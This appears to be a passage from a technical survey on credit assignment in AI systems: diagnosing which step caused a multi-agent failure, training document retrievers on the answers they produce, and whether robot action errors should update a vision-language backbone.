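| Guo and colleagues | Who&When Pro, Magentic-One system | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The higher scores come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures made by inserting errors into successful runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that its builders kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the step that caused each failure is known. But these failures are probably easier to diagnose than ordinary ones, which may contain several mistakes, because the rest of the run had been going well. Guo and colleagues also found that the logs could reveal the inserted step. In 636 of 811 runs, it was the only step whose text differed from a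 second record elsewhere in the log. They removed that record before testing, but a method that could read it might score well without diagnosing the failure.

### When no single step is to blame

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by simulated customer-service agents. They replayed each run to find the first action after which the task could no longer succeed, and only 66 (11.1%) contained one. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still achievable. By convention, the step labeled as the cause of such a failure is the one where the agent gave up, usually the last. On three groups of these runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replay could confirm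 a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

This shortcut is much weaker on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right for 16% of the shorter runs, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the longer ones. The original 8.8% accuracy on the longer runs was therefore worse than always naming the last step without using the log, but the best recent methods are well above both rules.

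Several mistakes can also contribute to the same failure. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another collection of annotated runs, 81% of the logs contain more than one marked error, with an average of four. For such cases, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides a test in which experts can give more than one attribution and explain their reasons. Scoring against a single label counts the other defensible answers as wrong, much as a difference reward credits one component with all of a gain that depended on two.

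### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A more demanding test is to act on the diagnosis and see whether the system then succeeds. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. They collected 62 recurring failures and gave the log of each one to 13 models. For each log, each model chose one step and an action to replace it. The simulator then ran five trials, each time returning to the moment before that step, carrying out the new action and letting the original agent continue.

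An agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help, so Canale and Soulis also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same point and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the new action. The result is in effect a difference reward for a diagnosis, with the agent's original action as the default. The correction was necessary because replays of the original action from a randomly chosen step succeeded 28% of the time.

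The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons, and there were five failures that no model fixed. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by replay, but would have ranked first if models were scored on agreement with the others' choice of step. This change of rank is weak evidence because the replay scores are so close together, but one individual case is clear. Seven models replaced an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five after the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five replays of the original refund. A test that accepted answers within one step of the label would have marked Gemini's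 diagnosis correct.

Explaining a failure afterwards is also easier for some models than preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it had the complete log and knew that the run had failed, but by 31 points when it watched the same runs as they happened and could replace one action. In the live runs, it tended to intervene early by making the agent read a document, and the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

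Replay requires restoring the exact earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not after a real system has sent an email or refunded a customer. A repair may also succeed at a step other than the original cause, because a later action can undo the damage. And a successful repair applies to a single run, while a team that wants to improve a component needs a change that helps on new tasks. Deng and colleagues tested whether DeFA's diagnoses help on new tasks by giving them to Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions for an agent. Accuracy on the test tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than when Trace2Skill used its own analysis of the runs.

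## What changes when a document retriever is trained on the answers it leads to?

Engineers can use credit for an outcome to train a component as well as to diagnose a failure. Document search suits this because the outcome is often a short answer that a program can check. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a retriever searches a large collection for passages that may help with a question, and a language model answers with those passages in its prompt. This lets the system use facts the language model never learned.

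The retriever is the upstream component, and the handful of passages it returns is the interface. A common design turns the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and gives a passage a high score if its vector points in a similar direction to the question's. The usual local loss rewards high scores for passages that people have marked as relevant. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2025) notes that many systems use ready-made retrievers with very little adaptation to the task.

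### Relevance and utility

A passage is *relevant* if a person judges it to be about the question's subject, and it has *utility* if it helps the reader do what they are trying to do. William Cooper drew this distinction in 1971 (recounted in *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Search engineers mostly optimised relevance because utility depends on what each reader knows and wants, which is hard to observe. Utility is easier to measure when the reader is a language model, because engineers can compare the model's answers with and without a passage.

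Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of passage $d$ for language model $M$ on question $q$ as

$$u(d;M,q)=\text{Acc}\big(M(q,d)\big)-\text{Acc}\big(M(q,\varnothing)\big),$$

the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage. On a single question, a passage is useful only if the model answers wrongly without it and correctly with it.

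They tested four language models on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Retriever's top 20 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Top 20 plus those people marked relevant | 61.2 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
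| Only those people marked relevant | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| Only those useful to that model | 80.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

The last row is an upper limit because the researchers chose its passages using the correct answers, which a working retriever doesn't have. The two rows above it are a fairer comparison. Both include every passage that people marked as relevant, and one also includes the retriever's top 20, which lowered accuracy by six to nine points.

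### How a passage on the right topic can mislead

Suppose someone asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the retriever finds a passage giving the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln. The passage is closely related to the question, and a language model may copy the wrong date from it. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and measures the risk by telling a model to answer from a passage or decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of a passage without the answer is the probability that the model does not decline.

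Researchers found that the higher a retriever ranked a wrong passage, the more that passage tended to distract the language model. Adding a second model to reorder the results made the wrong passages near the top even more distracting. The features that lead a retriever to rank a wrong passage highly probably also mislead the language model, so a better retriever may make fewer but more harmful mistakes.

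The standard scores for retrievers do not measure this harm. They model a person who reads down a list, skips what is useless and soon stops. Reciprocal rank, for example, is 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list and 1/5 if it is fifth. A language model receives all five passages together and might not ignore the useless ones.

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) examined both assumptions in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*. They gave six language models one passage that contained the answer and four that did not. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the four were strongly rather than weakly distracting. Qwen 7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 87.8% to 78.7%. The two sets would get the same standard scores.

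The order of the passages seems to matter less. In a controlled test, Qwen 7B did worst when the passage with the answer was in the middle, whereas standard scores fall steadily as that passage moves from first to last. But Trappolini and colleagues also built a score that ignores order. It adds up how likely the model is to answer from each passage that contains the answer, then subtracts a third of the distracting effect of the others. For each question, they drew ten random sets of five passages and checked how well different scores predicted whether each set would lead to a correct answer, a refusal or a wrong answer.

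The rank correlation, averaged over six models and five collections of questions, was 0.64 for the new score and 0.54 for nDCG, a standard score that gives less weight to lower positions. The share of relevant passages, which also ignores order, reached 0.58. Adding learned weights for each position to the new score hardly improved its correlation.

They also tested how much choosing better passages could help. From 25 retrieved passages, they picked the best five, either by relevance labels or by their own utility measure. Choosing by utility raised the share of correct answers by only 0.7 to 1.8 points, but it cut wrong answers by 40% to 68%. With Llama 70B, wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, mainly because the model declined to answer more often when none of its passages contained the answer. This is a large benefit for a medical service, where a wrong answer may be much worse than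 none.

### Passing the answer's gradient to the retriever

In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a retriever without labels for passages. They hid a name or date in a sentence, had the retriever look for documents, and trained a language model to fill the gap using the documents it found. The language model's loss on this task also updated the retriever. They then fine-tuned the system on questions.

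Let $f(z)$ be the score that the retriever gives document $z$ for a particular question. The retriever converts the scores into probabilities, and the probability of the correct answer $y$ is a weighted average over the documents:

$$p(z)=\frac{e^{f(z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{f(z')}},\qquad p(y)=\sum_z p(z)\,p(y|z).$$

Here $p(y|z)$ is the probability that the language model gives the correct answer after reading $z$. Raising $f(z)$ slightly increases $p(z)$ at the rate $p(z)(1-p(z))$ and reduces every other document's probability at the rate $p(z)p(z')$. Adding up the effects on $p(y)$ gives

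$$\frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial f(z)}=p(z)\,p(y|z)-p(z)\sum_{z'}p(z')\,p(y|z')=p(z)\big[p(y|z)-p(y)\big].$$

Training maximises $\log p(y)$, so we divide by $p(y)$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial f(z)}=\left[\frac{p(y|z)}{p(y)}-1\right]p(z).$$

Training raises a document's score if the language model does better with it than it does on average across the documents the retriever chooses, and lowers the score if the model does worse.

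| Document | $p(z)$ | $p(y\vert z)$ | $p(z)\,p(y\vert z)$ | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.41 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | +0.47 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

The fourth column adds up to $p(y)=0.31$. The push on B is $(0.8/0.31-1)\times 0.3=0.47$. A and C are equally unhelpful, but A gets six times the push because the retriever gave it six times the probability. Adding each push to its document's score changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, and raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.31 to about 0.45.

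Nobody had to mark B as relevant. Because the formula sums over documents, training also doesn't require sampling them, which the score-function estimator does. But the training program cannot run the language model on millions of documents for each question, so Guu and colleagues summed over only eight candidates. *BERAG* (2026) uses a similar sum, computed one word of the answer at a time, to train a system that answers questions about images.

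### Credit for an answer the model already knew

If the language model would give the right answer with probability 0.9 whichever document it read, then $p(y)$ is also 0.9 and all three pushes are zero. They should be zero, since no document helped. A cruder method that marked a document as useful whenever the answer was correct would usually reward all three documents.

The formula can still reward irrelevant documents. Suppose the model can answer the question without retrieval, B and C are irrelevant, and A is a distractor that lowers the probability of a correct answer to 0.5. Then $p(y)$ is 0.66, and the pushes are −0.15 for A, +0.11 for B and +0.04 for C. The retriever correctly learns to avoid A, but it also learns to favour B, which would not help a model that needed a document to answer.

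Guu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding an empty document to the candidates. When the model can predict the hidden text without a document, the empty one can take some of the credit that would otherwise go to unrelated documents. Because the same empty document is always available, the retriever can learn when to choose it. Hiding names and dates also helped, because the language model can often guess an ordinary word from the rest of the sentence. On Natural Questions, the system answered 38.2% of questions correctly after training with names and dates hidden, compared with 32.3% after training with random pieces of text hidden.

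Training can also fail at the start if the untrained retriever returns unrelated documents, because the language model learns to ignore them. Every document then leads to the same probability of a correct answer, so the retriever gets no gradient and cannot improve. To avoid this, Guu and colleagues first trained the retriever on an easier task, finding the document that a given sentence came from.

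Scoring documents by the answers they lead to can work worse than using relevance labels. An earlier method, eRAG, gives the language model one passage at a time and measures how many words its answer shares with the correct one. When Trappolini and colleagues used eRAG to pick five passages, the models answered 61% to 67% of questions correctly, compared with 72% to 78% with relevance labels. The researchers attribute the gap to the word-overlap measure and eRAG's failure to penalise distractors. eRAG may also have credited passages for answers the models already knew, since it sometimes preferred passages without the answer. Those choices could lower the score because the test counted an answer as correct only if at least one passage supported it.

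### How much do the answers improve?

Guu and colleagues separated the retriever's contribution from the language model's by resetting one or both to their state before joint training, then fine-tuning each combination on questions. With both reset, the system answered 31.3% of the questions correctly. Keeping only the trained language model gave 35.3%, keeping only the trained retriever gave 37.4%, and keeping both gave 38.2%. The trained retriever alone therefore produced most of the gain. Before fine-tuning, the trained retriever found the answer in its top five documents for 38.5% of questions, compared with 13.9% for the reset retriever.

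When training sums over only the top few documents, a useful document outside them gets no credit. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*. They add a second retriever, used only during training, that sees the correct answer as well as the question, which makes useful passages easier to find.

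The second retriever proposes a passage $h$ with probability $q(h)$, and the training program gives it the weight

$$w(h)=\frac{p(h)\,p(y|h)}{q(h)}.$$

The program accepts the new passage if its weight is higher than that of the last accepted passage. Otherwise, it accepts the new passage with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, and keeps the old passage if the new one is rejected. It then treats the accepted passages as correct labels for training both retrievers and the language model.

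In the three-document example, suppose the second retriever proposes each document equally often. The program would always accept a move from A to B but accept a move from B to A only a quarter of the time, since 0.06 is a quarter of 0.24. In the long run, 77% of its labels would be B, which is the probability that B was the document used, given that the answer was correct. Subtracting B's original 30% gives the push of 0.47 in REALM's formula.

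Cao and colleagues compared their method with the sum over the top ten passages and with a variational method, which also uses a second retriever but has noisier gradients. All three methods trained the retriever together with the language model Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly and how often the retriever put the best passage first or in its top ten.

| Questions | Training method | Correct answers | Best passage first | Best passage in top ten |
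|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Retriever not yet trained jointly | – | 26.25 | 63.73 |
| Natural Questions | Sum over top ten | 50.52 | 27.58 | 66.97 |
| Natural Questions | Variational | 49.03 | 26.95 | 64.04 |
| Natural Questions | Joint stochastic approximation | 51.05 | 29.23 | 67.27 |
| TriviaQA | Retriever not yet trained jointly | – | 33.33 | 66.73 |
| TriviaQA | Sum over top ten | 72.82 | 36.01 | 69.48 |
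| TriviaQA | Variational | 72.26 | 36.81 | 70.07 |
| TriviaQA | Joint stochastic approximation | 75.23 | 37.39 | 70.67 |

Compared with the simple sum, the new method raised accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, but by only half a point on Natural Questions, a difference that could be chance. Retrieval gains were also modest on these two sets but much larger on MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches. There, the retriever put the best passage first for 10.5% of questions before joint training and 24.8% after training with the new method, compared with 23.2% for the simple sum.

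A small mismatch between retrieval and answer quality remained even though every method trained on the answers. On TriviaQA, the variational method found the best passage more often than the simple sum did, but its answers were slightly worse. The retrieval scores are a proxy, because GPT-4o chose the "best" passage for each question from 100 candidates. The results show which kind of joint training works best, but they don't show how much it improves on separate training, because there are no answer scores for a system with the original retriever.

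### Keeping the index up to date

Retrievers are fast because they search an index of passage vectors computed in advance. But training the part of the retriever that produces those vectors makes the stored ones out of date, or *stale*, so the search returns passages that the current retriever would not retrieve with fresh vectors.

Guu and colleagues rebuilt their index about every 500 training steps, on separate hardware so that training could continue. When they rebuilt it 30 times less often, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the 31.3% they got without any joint training. The share with the answer in the top five documents fell from 38.5% to 15.1%.

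Cao and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by freezing the passage vectors and training only the part of the retriever that reads the question, which gives up some of the possible improvement. On a set of conversations with 68,000 passages to search, they also tried training the passage vectors and rebuilding the index every 100 steps, which took under two minutes each time. The retriever then put the best passage first 49.4% of the time, up from 40.4%. But rebuilding an index of 24 million Wikipedia passages took six hours on their hardware, so doing it every 100 steps would add 50 days to a run of 20,000 steps. Rebuilding every 2,000 to 5,000 steps brought little benefit.

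*CLaRa* (2025) also keeps its passage vectors frozen. It first compresses each document into a few vectors, which the language model reads instead of the document's text, so the answer loss can train both the language model and the part of the retriever that encodes the question.

### Noisy labels

Many engineers run the language model with different passages, label each passage by the answer it leads to, and train the retriever on those labels, so no gradient has to pass from the language model to the retriever. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *R3AG*, warn that the correctness of a single generated answer can be a noisy label. They train a system that chooses between retrievers, and their labels combine the correctness of the answer with partial credit for overlapping words and the retriever's average accuracy on other questions.

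The noise is worse when a language model searches several times before answering, because later searches can lead to a correct answer despite a bad passage or a wrong answer despite a good one. For each search, *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries 20 candidate passages and lets the model continue from each one to a final answer. It uses a passage as a positive example only if the final answer is correct and another language model rates the passage at least 60 out of 100 for relevance. If no passage meets both conditions, it discards the search. Relevance is no longer the main objective, but requiring it helps keep the retriever from learning from passages that led to a correct answer by chance.

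Liu and colleagues then alternate between training the searching model and the retriever, since a better retriever changes what the model learns to search for, and better searches provide new training data for the retriever. Across seven question sets, the resulting retriever did better than ready-made retrievers and retrievers trained on the answers to single searches.

*Skill-Venus* (2026) trains a retriever to find written instructions, called skills, for AI agents. The training labels come from about 392,000 recorded runs. They depend on what the agent did in the ten steps or fewer after reading a skill, regardless of whether the agent finished the task. This removes the noise from later events, but a skill that helps for a few steps may still lead the agent towards failure.

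### A retriever fitted to one language model

A retriever trained on one language model's answers may suit other models less well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving each model the passages that had been useful to another. Qwen3-8B answered 58.4% of Natural Questions correctly when given all of the retriever's top 20 passages. With only the passages from that set that had been useful to Qwen3-8B itself, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, but with only those that had been useful to Llama, it fell to 55.0%.

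Much of this gap may come from how usefulness is defined, rather than from models needing different passages. No passage counts as useful to a model that already knows the answer, so Llama's list is empty for every question it can answer alone, which is 76% of the questions on TriviaQA. Qwen3-8B knows fewer of the answers, and Llama's list would give it no help with the ones that only Llama knows. Passages that people marked as relevant aren't missing for these questions, which may be why they usually came second to a model's own.

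Some of the difference may come from how easily a model can predict a passage's wording. Among the passages that people marked as relevant, those that helped a model tended to have wording that was more predictable to it. But when the models had to choose useful passages without knowing the correct answers, they gained little from using their own choices instead of another model's. Llama answered 59.0% of Natural Questions correctly with the passages it chose and 60.2% with those Qwen3-14B chose. Amiraz and colleagues likewise found that passages that distracted one model tended to distract others.

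A retriever that has learned to avoid distractors should therefore remain useful when a team changes its language model. But what it learned about the old model's gaps in knowledge may no longer help. If it learned to return nothing on subjects the old model could answer questions about without documents, the new model could be left without the facts it needs.

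## Should a robot's action errors retrain its vision and language model?

Guu and colleagues had to pretrain their retriever before joint training could work, because an untrained retriever gave the language model nothing useful to read. In robots, the untrained component is usually downstream. The vision-language model that interprets the camera image and the instruction has already learned a great deal, but the action module that uses its output usually starts with random parameters. The module's early errors may be a poor guide to how the vision-language model should change.

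In *coupled training*, the action module's loss updates both the module and the vision-language model behind it, which robotics papers call the *backbone*. In *insulated training*, engineers block the gradient between the two, so the loss updates only the action module. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a coupled system. *LabVLA* (2026) describes an insulated system for laboratory robots and reports that coupling made the backbone's features less reliable.

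### What the gradient would change

An action module outputs a short series of movements at a time, such as the next second of an arm's motion. Many modules learn to do this by *flow matching*. The training program takes a demonstrated movement $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them in a random proportion $t$:

$$a_t=t\,a+(1-t)\,\epsilon.$$

The module receives this mixture and the backbone's features, and learns to predict $a-\epsilon$, the change from the noise to the movement. Suppose the arm should move 4 cm and the random number is −2. If $t$ is 0.25, the mixture is −0.5 and the correct prediction is 6. To control the robot, the module starts from a new random number and follows its predictions in a few small steps, so if it starts at −2, it should arrive at 4.

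The movement loss can reach the backbone only through the features $h$ that the action module reads, so the backbone's gradient depends on the module's own parameters. While these are still close to random, the gradient adjusts the backbone to suit a module that will soon be quite different. Insulated training avoids this by giving the module $\text{sg}(h)$ instead of $h$, where sg is the *stop-gradient* operator. *FineART* (2026) defines it in one line:

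$$\text{sg}(h)=h,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{sg}(h)}{\partial h}=0.$$

The module therefore reads the same features as before, but its errors cannot change them.

Insulating a backbone is different from freezing it, because other losses can still update it. Engineers often continue to train the backbone on captions and questions about images, so that it keeps its general knowledge. Many also train it to predict the robot's movements as *action tokens*. A method called FAST produces these tokens by converting a series of movements into frequencies, rounding the results and compressing common patterns, and the backbone learns to predict the tokens as it would predict words. Leaving aside the weight that engineers give each loss, the backbone's gradient is

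$$g=g_{\text{language}}+A\,g_{\text{tokens}}+C\,g_{\text{movement}},$$

where $A$ is 1 if the backbone trains on action tokens and $C$ is 1 if training is coupled. If both are 0, the backbone has no loss that directly rewards it for representing movement.

### The case for insulation

The best-known argument for insulating the vision and language model from action errors comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) examines the company's earlier model, π0, which coupled a new action module to the vision-language model PaliGemma. In one test, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of rubbish instead. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a tennis player who practises a backhand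 and becomes worse at understanding the trainer.

Driess and colleagues proposed blocking the movement gradient and training the backbone on action tokens and general vision-language data instead. The tokens serve only as a training signal, and the action module produces the movements, as it did in π0. π0-FAST, which controlled the robot with tokens alone, needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement and often lacked the precision to open a drawer.

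On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new system to reach a similar level of performance. But π0 trained without action tokens or vision-language data, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from blocking the gradient. Much of it probably came from the tokens, since π0-FAST, which has no separate action module, learned about as quickly as the new system.

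A fairer comparison is between the new system and an otherwise identical version that let the gradient through. That version had trouble following instructions when the robot put objects in a drawer in a place it had not seen in training. It did well at clearing a table when the training data came from one type of robot, but it completed less of the task than the new system when the data came from many types. Driess and colleagues ran only ten attempts per task for each system, so small differences are uncertain.

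Freezing the backbone gave very poor results, with scores as low as 0%. Driess and colleagues concluded that the features of a model trained only on images and text are not good enough for control. Freezing the vision encoder also hurt performance in *VLM4VLA*. Driess and colleagues therefore call blocking the gradient sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions, which means that $C$ in the formula above may be 0 only when $A$ is 1.

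When the backbone also trained on general vision-language data, the robot could follow instructions well even in the coupled version, where action errors retrain the backbone. Removing that data hurt the coupled version most. The data therefore offers some of the same protection as the stop-gradient, which keeps action errors from changing the backbone, and a team that already uses the data may gain less from the stop-gradient. The data was also particularly important for handling objects that were not in the robot's training recordings. Even with both the data and the stop-gradient, the robot sometimes ignored its instructions.

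*Wiring Matters* (2026) provides newer evidence that a gradient from an added module can do harm. Its robot model succeeded in 96.2% of attempts when a stop-gradient kept the extra module's gradient from reaching the backbone, and in 85.5% when the gradient could pass. The second figure is 7.6 points below the success rate of the same model with no extra module. The harm was mostly in tasks that depend on understanding the instruction. However, the extra module made auxiliary predictions about how to handle objects and did not control the robot. Objective mismatch could explain the harm, because the module's loss was another local loss. The result therefore does not show that movement errors would have the same effect.

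Insulation has become a standard technique. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists it as a refinement for many kinds of action module.

### Separating the gradient from the action tokens

Driess and colleagues never tested an insulated backbone that learned without action tokens, so they could not separate the effects of blocking the gradient and training on the tokens. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, an NVIDIA study by Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), varied the two independently. The researchers trained four versions of a driving model, one for each combination of $A$ and $C$. All four had the same starting parameters, number of training steps and vision-language training. To switch the tokens off, the researchers removed only the loss on future movements and left the weights of the other language losses unchanged.

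They evaluated the models in two ways. *Open-loop evaluation* compares a model's predictions with a recording, so the predictions don't affect what the model sees next. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the model's outputs control the car or robot, so each action changes the next input. If a model steers half a metre too far to the left in an open-loop test, the next image still shows the road from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the road from half a metre to the left, and the model has to recover.

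The open-loop score was the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions $\hat p_i$ and $p_i$ at 64 moments over the next 6.4 seconds:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\lVert\hat p_i-p_i\rVert.$$

Without action tokens, coupling reduced this error by about 26% on 1,434 ordinary examples and 24% on 273 unusual ones. With action tokens, coupling made little difference, and the insulated model was slightly better on the ordinary examples. A team that ran only this test could reasonably conclude that insulation does not hurt performance as long as the backbone learns from action tokens.

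In a closed-loop test, Hancock and colleagues ran each model five times in 827 simulated traffic scenes and measured its progress along the route on a scale from 0 to 1. Coupling raised average progress from 0.600 to 0.703 with action tokens and from 0.425 to 0.601 without them. The gain with action tokens is substantial even though the open-loop errors were nearly equal, which is one reason to be wary of judging driving by open-loop scores.

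The four results also show how far the two training signals can replace each other. Starting from 0.425, action tokens alone added 0.175, coupling alone added 0.176, and using both added 0.278. Using both would have added 0.351 if the signals were independent, and no more than one signal alone if they were perfect substitutes, so each seems to provide some information that the other does not.

To check whether coupling damaged the backbone's language, Hancock and colleagues also had it explain its driving decisions. A separate model judged whether each explanation matched a reference. With action tokens, 64.7% of the insulated model's explanations passed on the ordinary examples, compared with 64.9% of the coupled model's. Without tokens, the figures were 56.6% and 63.5%. Insulation had no consistent advantage in their other comparisons. Explaining driving decisions is a narrow test, and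 a backbone could pass it after losing much of its knowledge of other subjects.

### Robot arms

Hancock and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models that control a robot arm. One was their own rebuilt version of π0.5, the successor to π0, and the other was the open model from *MolmoAct2* (2026). They tested every version 50 times on each of three simulated tasks. The score is the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed. In the pan-cleaning task, for example, the robot had to reach a sponge, lift it and place it on the pan, but did not have to scrub.

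| Training | Rebuilt π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated, no action tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Insulated, with action tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, with action tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Coupled, no action tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Coupling raised scores in all four comparisons, though by only 2.3 points for MolmoAct2 with action tokens. Without action tokens, it more than doubled both models' scores. Action tokens helped the insulated models, as they had in driving, but not the coupled ones, and they lowered the coupled MolmoAct2's score by about 12 points. The token loss and the movement loss may have caused conflicting updates to the backbone, but Hancock and colleagues did not test this, and they trained each version only once.

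The original π0.5, an insulated model, scored 40.0% on this benchmark in another group's tests, higher than every version in the table. It trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, while the rebuilt version relied mainly on a 350-hour dataset. This difference in data is too large for the comparison to isolate the effect of gradients, but the score does show that an insulated model can perform well.

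All these tests took place in simulation. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (X Square Robot, 2026) had already reported a similar comparison on physical robots. The company trained four versions of a model for 70,000 steps each and scored their progress on five tasks.

| Training | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| Coupled, with action tokens | 57.0% |
| Insulated at first, then coupled, with action tokens | 49.6% |
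| Coupled, no action tokens | 36.6% |
| Insulated, with action tokens | 31.9% |

The insulated version did worst on every robot task, although it was slightly better at answering questions about images. Its action module also ended training with a higher loss than the coupled version's, which suggests that the backbone's features lacked some of what the module needed. Even a small gradient from the movement loss was useful. It supplied only about 5% of the backbone's update after the early part of training, but blocking it lowered performance by 25 points.

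This result conflicts with that of Driess and colleagues, who also used physical robots and trained both versions on action tokens and vision-language data. The two companies used different robots, data, tokens and training methods, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Driess and colleagues also paid more attention to whether the robot chose the object named in the instruction, and they found the clearest harm from coupling there.

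### Which part should learn first?

If the harm comes from an untrained action module, the order of training should matter. Hancock and colleagues tested this by training either the backbone or the action module alone for 100,000 steps, then both together for 200,000. The table compares these schedules with training both parts together from the start, and also gives the share of simulated runs in which the car caused a collision.

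| Trained first | Action tokens | Progress, insulated | Progress, coupled | At-fault collisions, insulated | At-fault collisions, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | 0.600 | 0.703 | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Neither | No | 0.425 | 0.601 | 18.7% | 12.7% |
| Backbone | Yes | 0.648 | 0.646 | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| Backbone | No | 0.555 | 0.587 | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Action module | Yes | 0.597 | 0.625 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
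| Action module | No | 0.538 | 0.604 | 18.2% | 13.9% |

When the backbone trained first on action tokens, coupling made no difference to progress. The backbone had already spent 100,000 steps learning to predict movements before the action module was added, so it may have had little left to learn from the module's errors. Developers who train the backbone first may lose little by insulating it from those errors. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 both follow this order. *MolmoAct2* argues that learning a new set of tokens and a continuous controller at the same time makes training unnecessarily difficult.

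Coupling did less well on collisions. With action tokens, the coupled model caused more collisions under every schedule, though the difference was negligible when both parts trained together. When the backbone trained first, longer journeys do not explain the increase, because both models drove about 129 metres on average. Under that schedule, coupling raised the combined rate of at-fault collisions and runs in which the car left the road from 20.3% to 28.2%. Without action tokens, coupling reduced at-fault collisions under all three schedules. Coupling also reduced total collisions, including those that were not the car's fault, in all six comparisons, with and without action tokens.

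The coupled model that made the most progress, scoring 0.703, left the road or caused a collision in 22.6% of runs, compared with 20.3% for the insulated model that scored 0.648. That gap is small, and Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once because each run took about 15,000 hours of GPU time. Their confidence intervals for open-loop error cover variation between test examples, but not between repeated training runs of the same model. Comparisons between schedules need extra caution because the action module received about twice as many updates when it trained first as when the backbone trained first.

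Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, argue that training the action module in advance matters more than blocking its gradient. In robot recordings, one instruction accompanies a long series of images and movements. A new module can learn to predict many of the movements from the images alone, and its gradient may then train the backbone to ignore the instruction. They therefore trained the module first on images and movements without instructions, keeping the backbone frozen, and added the instructions in a second stage.

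The tests covered four groups of simulated pick-and-place tasks, three of which involved unfamiliar objects, containers or surroundings. The module's preparatory stage raised average success from 61% to 83% for the coupled model and from 57% to about 81% for the insulated one. The choice between coupling and insulation changed the average by only two to four points. The insulated model was still slightly better in the hardest group, with 62% against 58%.

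### Can a frozen backbone ever work?

In the insulated versions that Xu and colleagues trained, the backbone appears not to have been updated, since the action loss could not reach it and they did not train it on anything else. These versions still succeeded about 81% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of frozen backbones in the experiments by Driess and colleagues.

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that frozen backbones could do even better. They attached action modules of the same design to backbones with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and trained only the modules. Average success on four sets of simulated Libero tasks ranged from 90.7% with a 2-billion-parameter backbone to 96.1% with the largest. The published figure for π0 is 94.2%. When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings, success with the largest backbone fell to 45.1%, but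 none of the smaller ones exceeded 31.3%. On a physical robot, the largest backbone plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for a 2-billion-parameter backbone.

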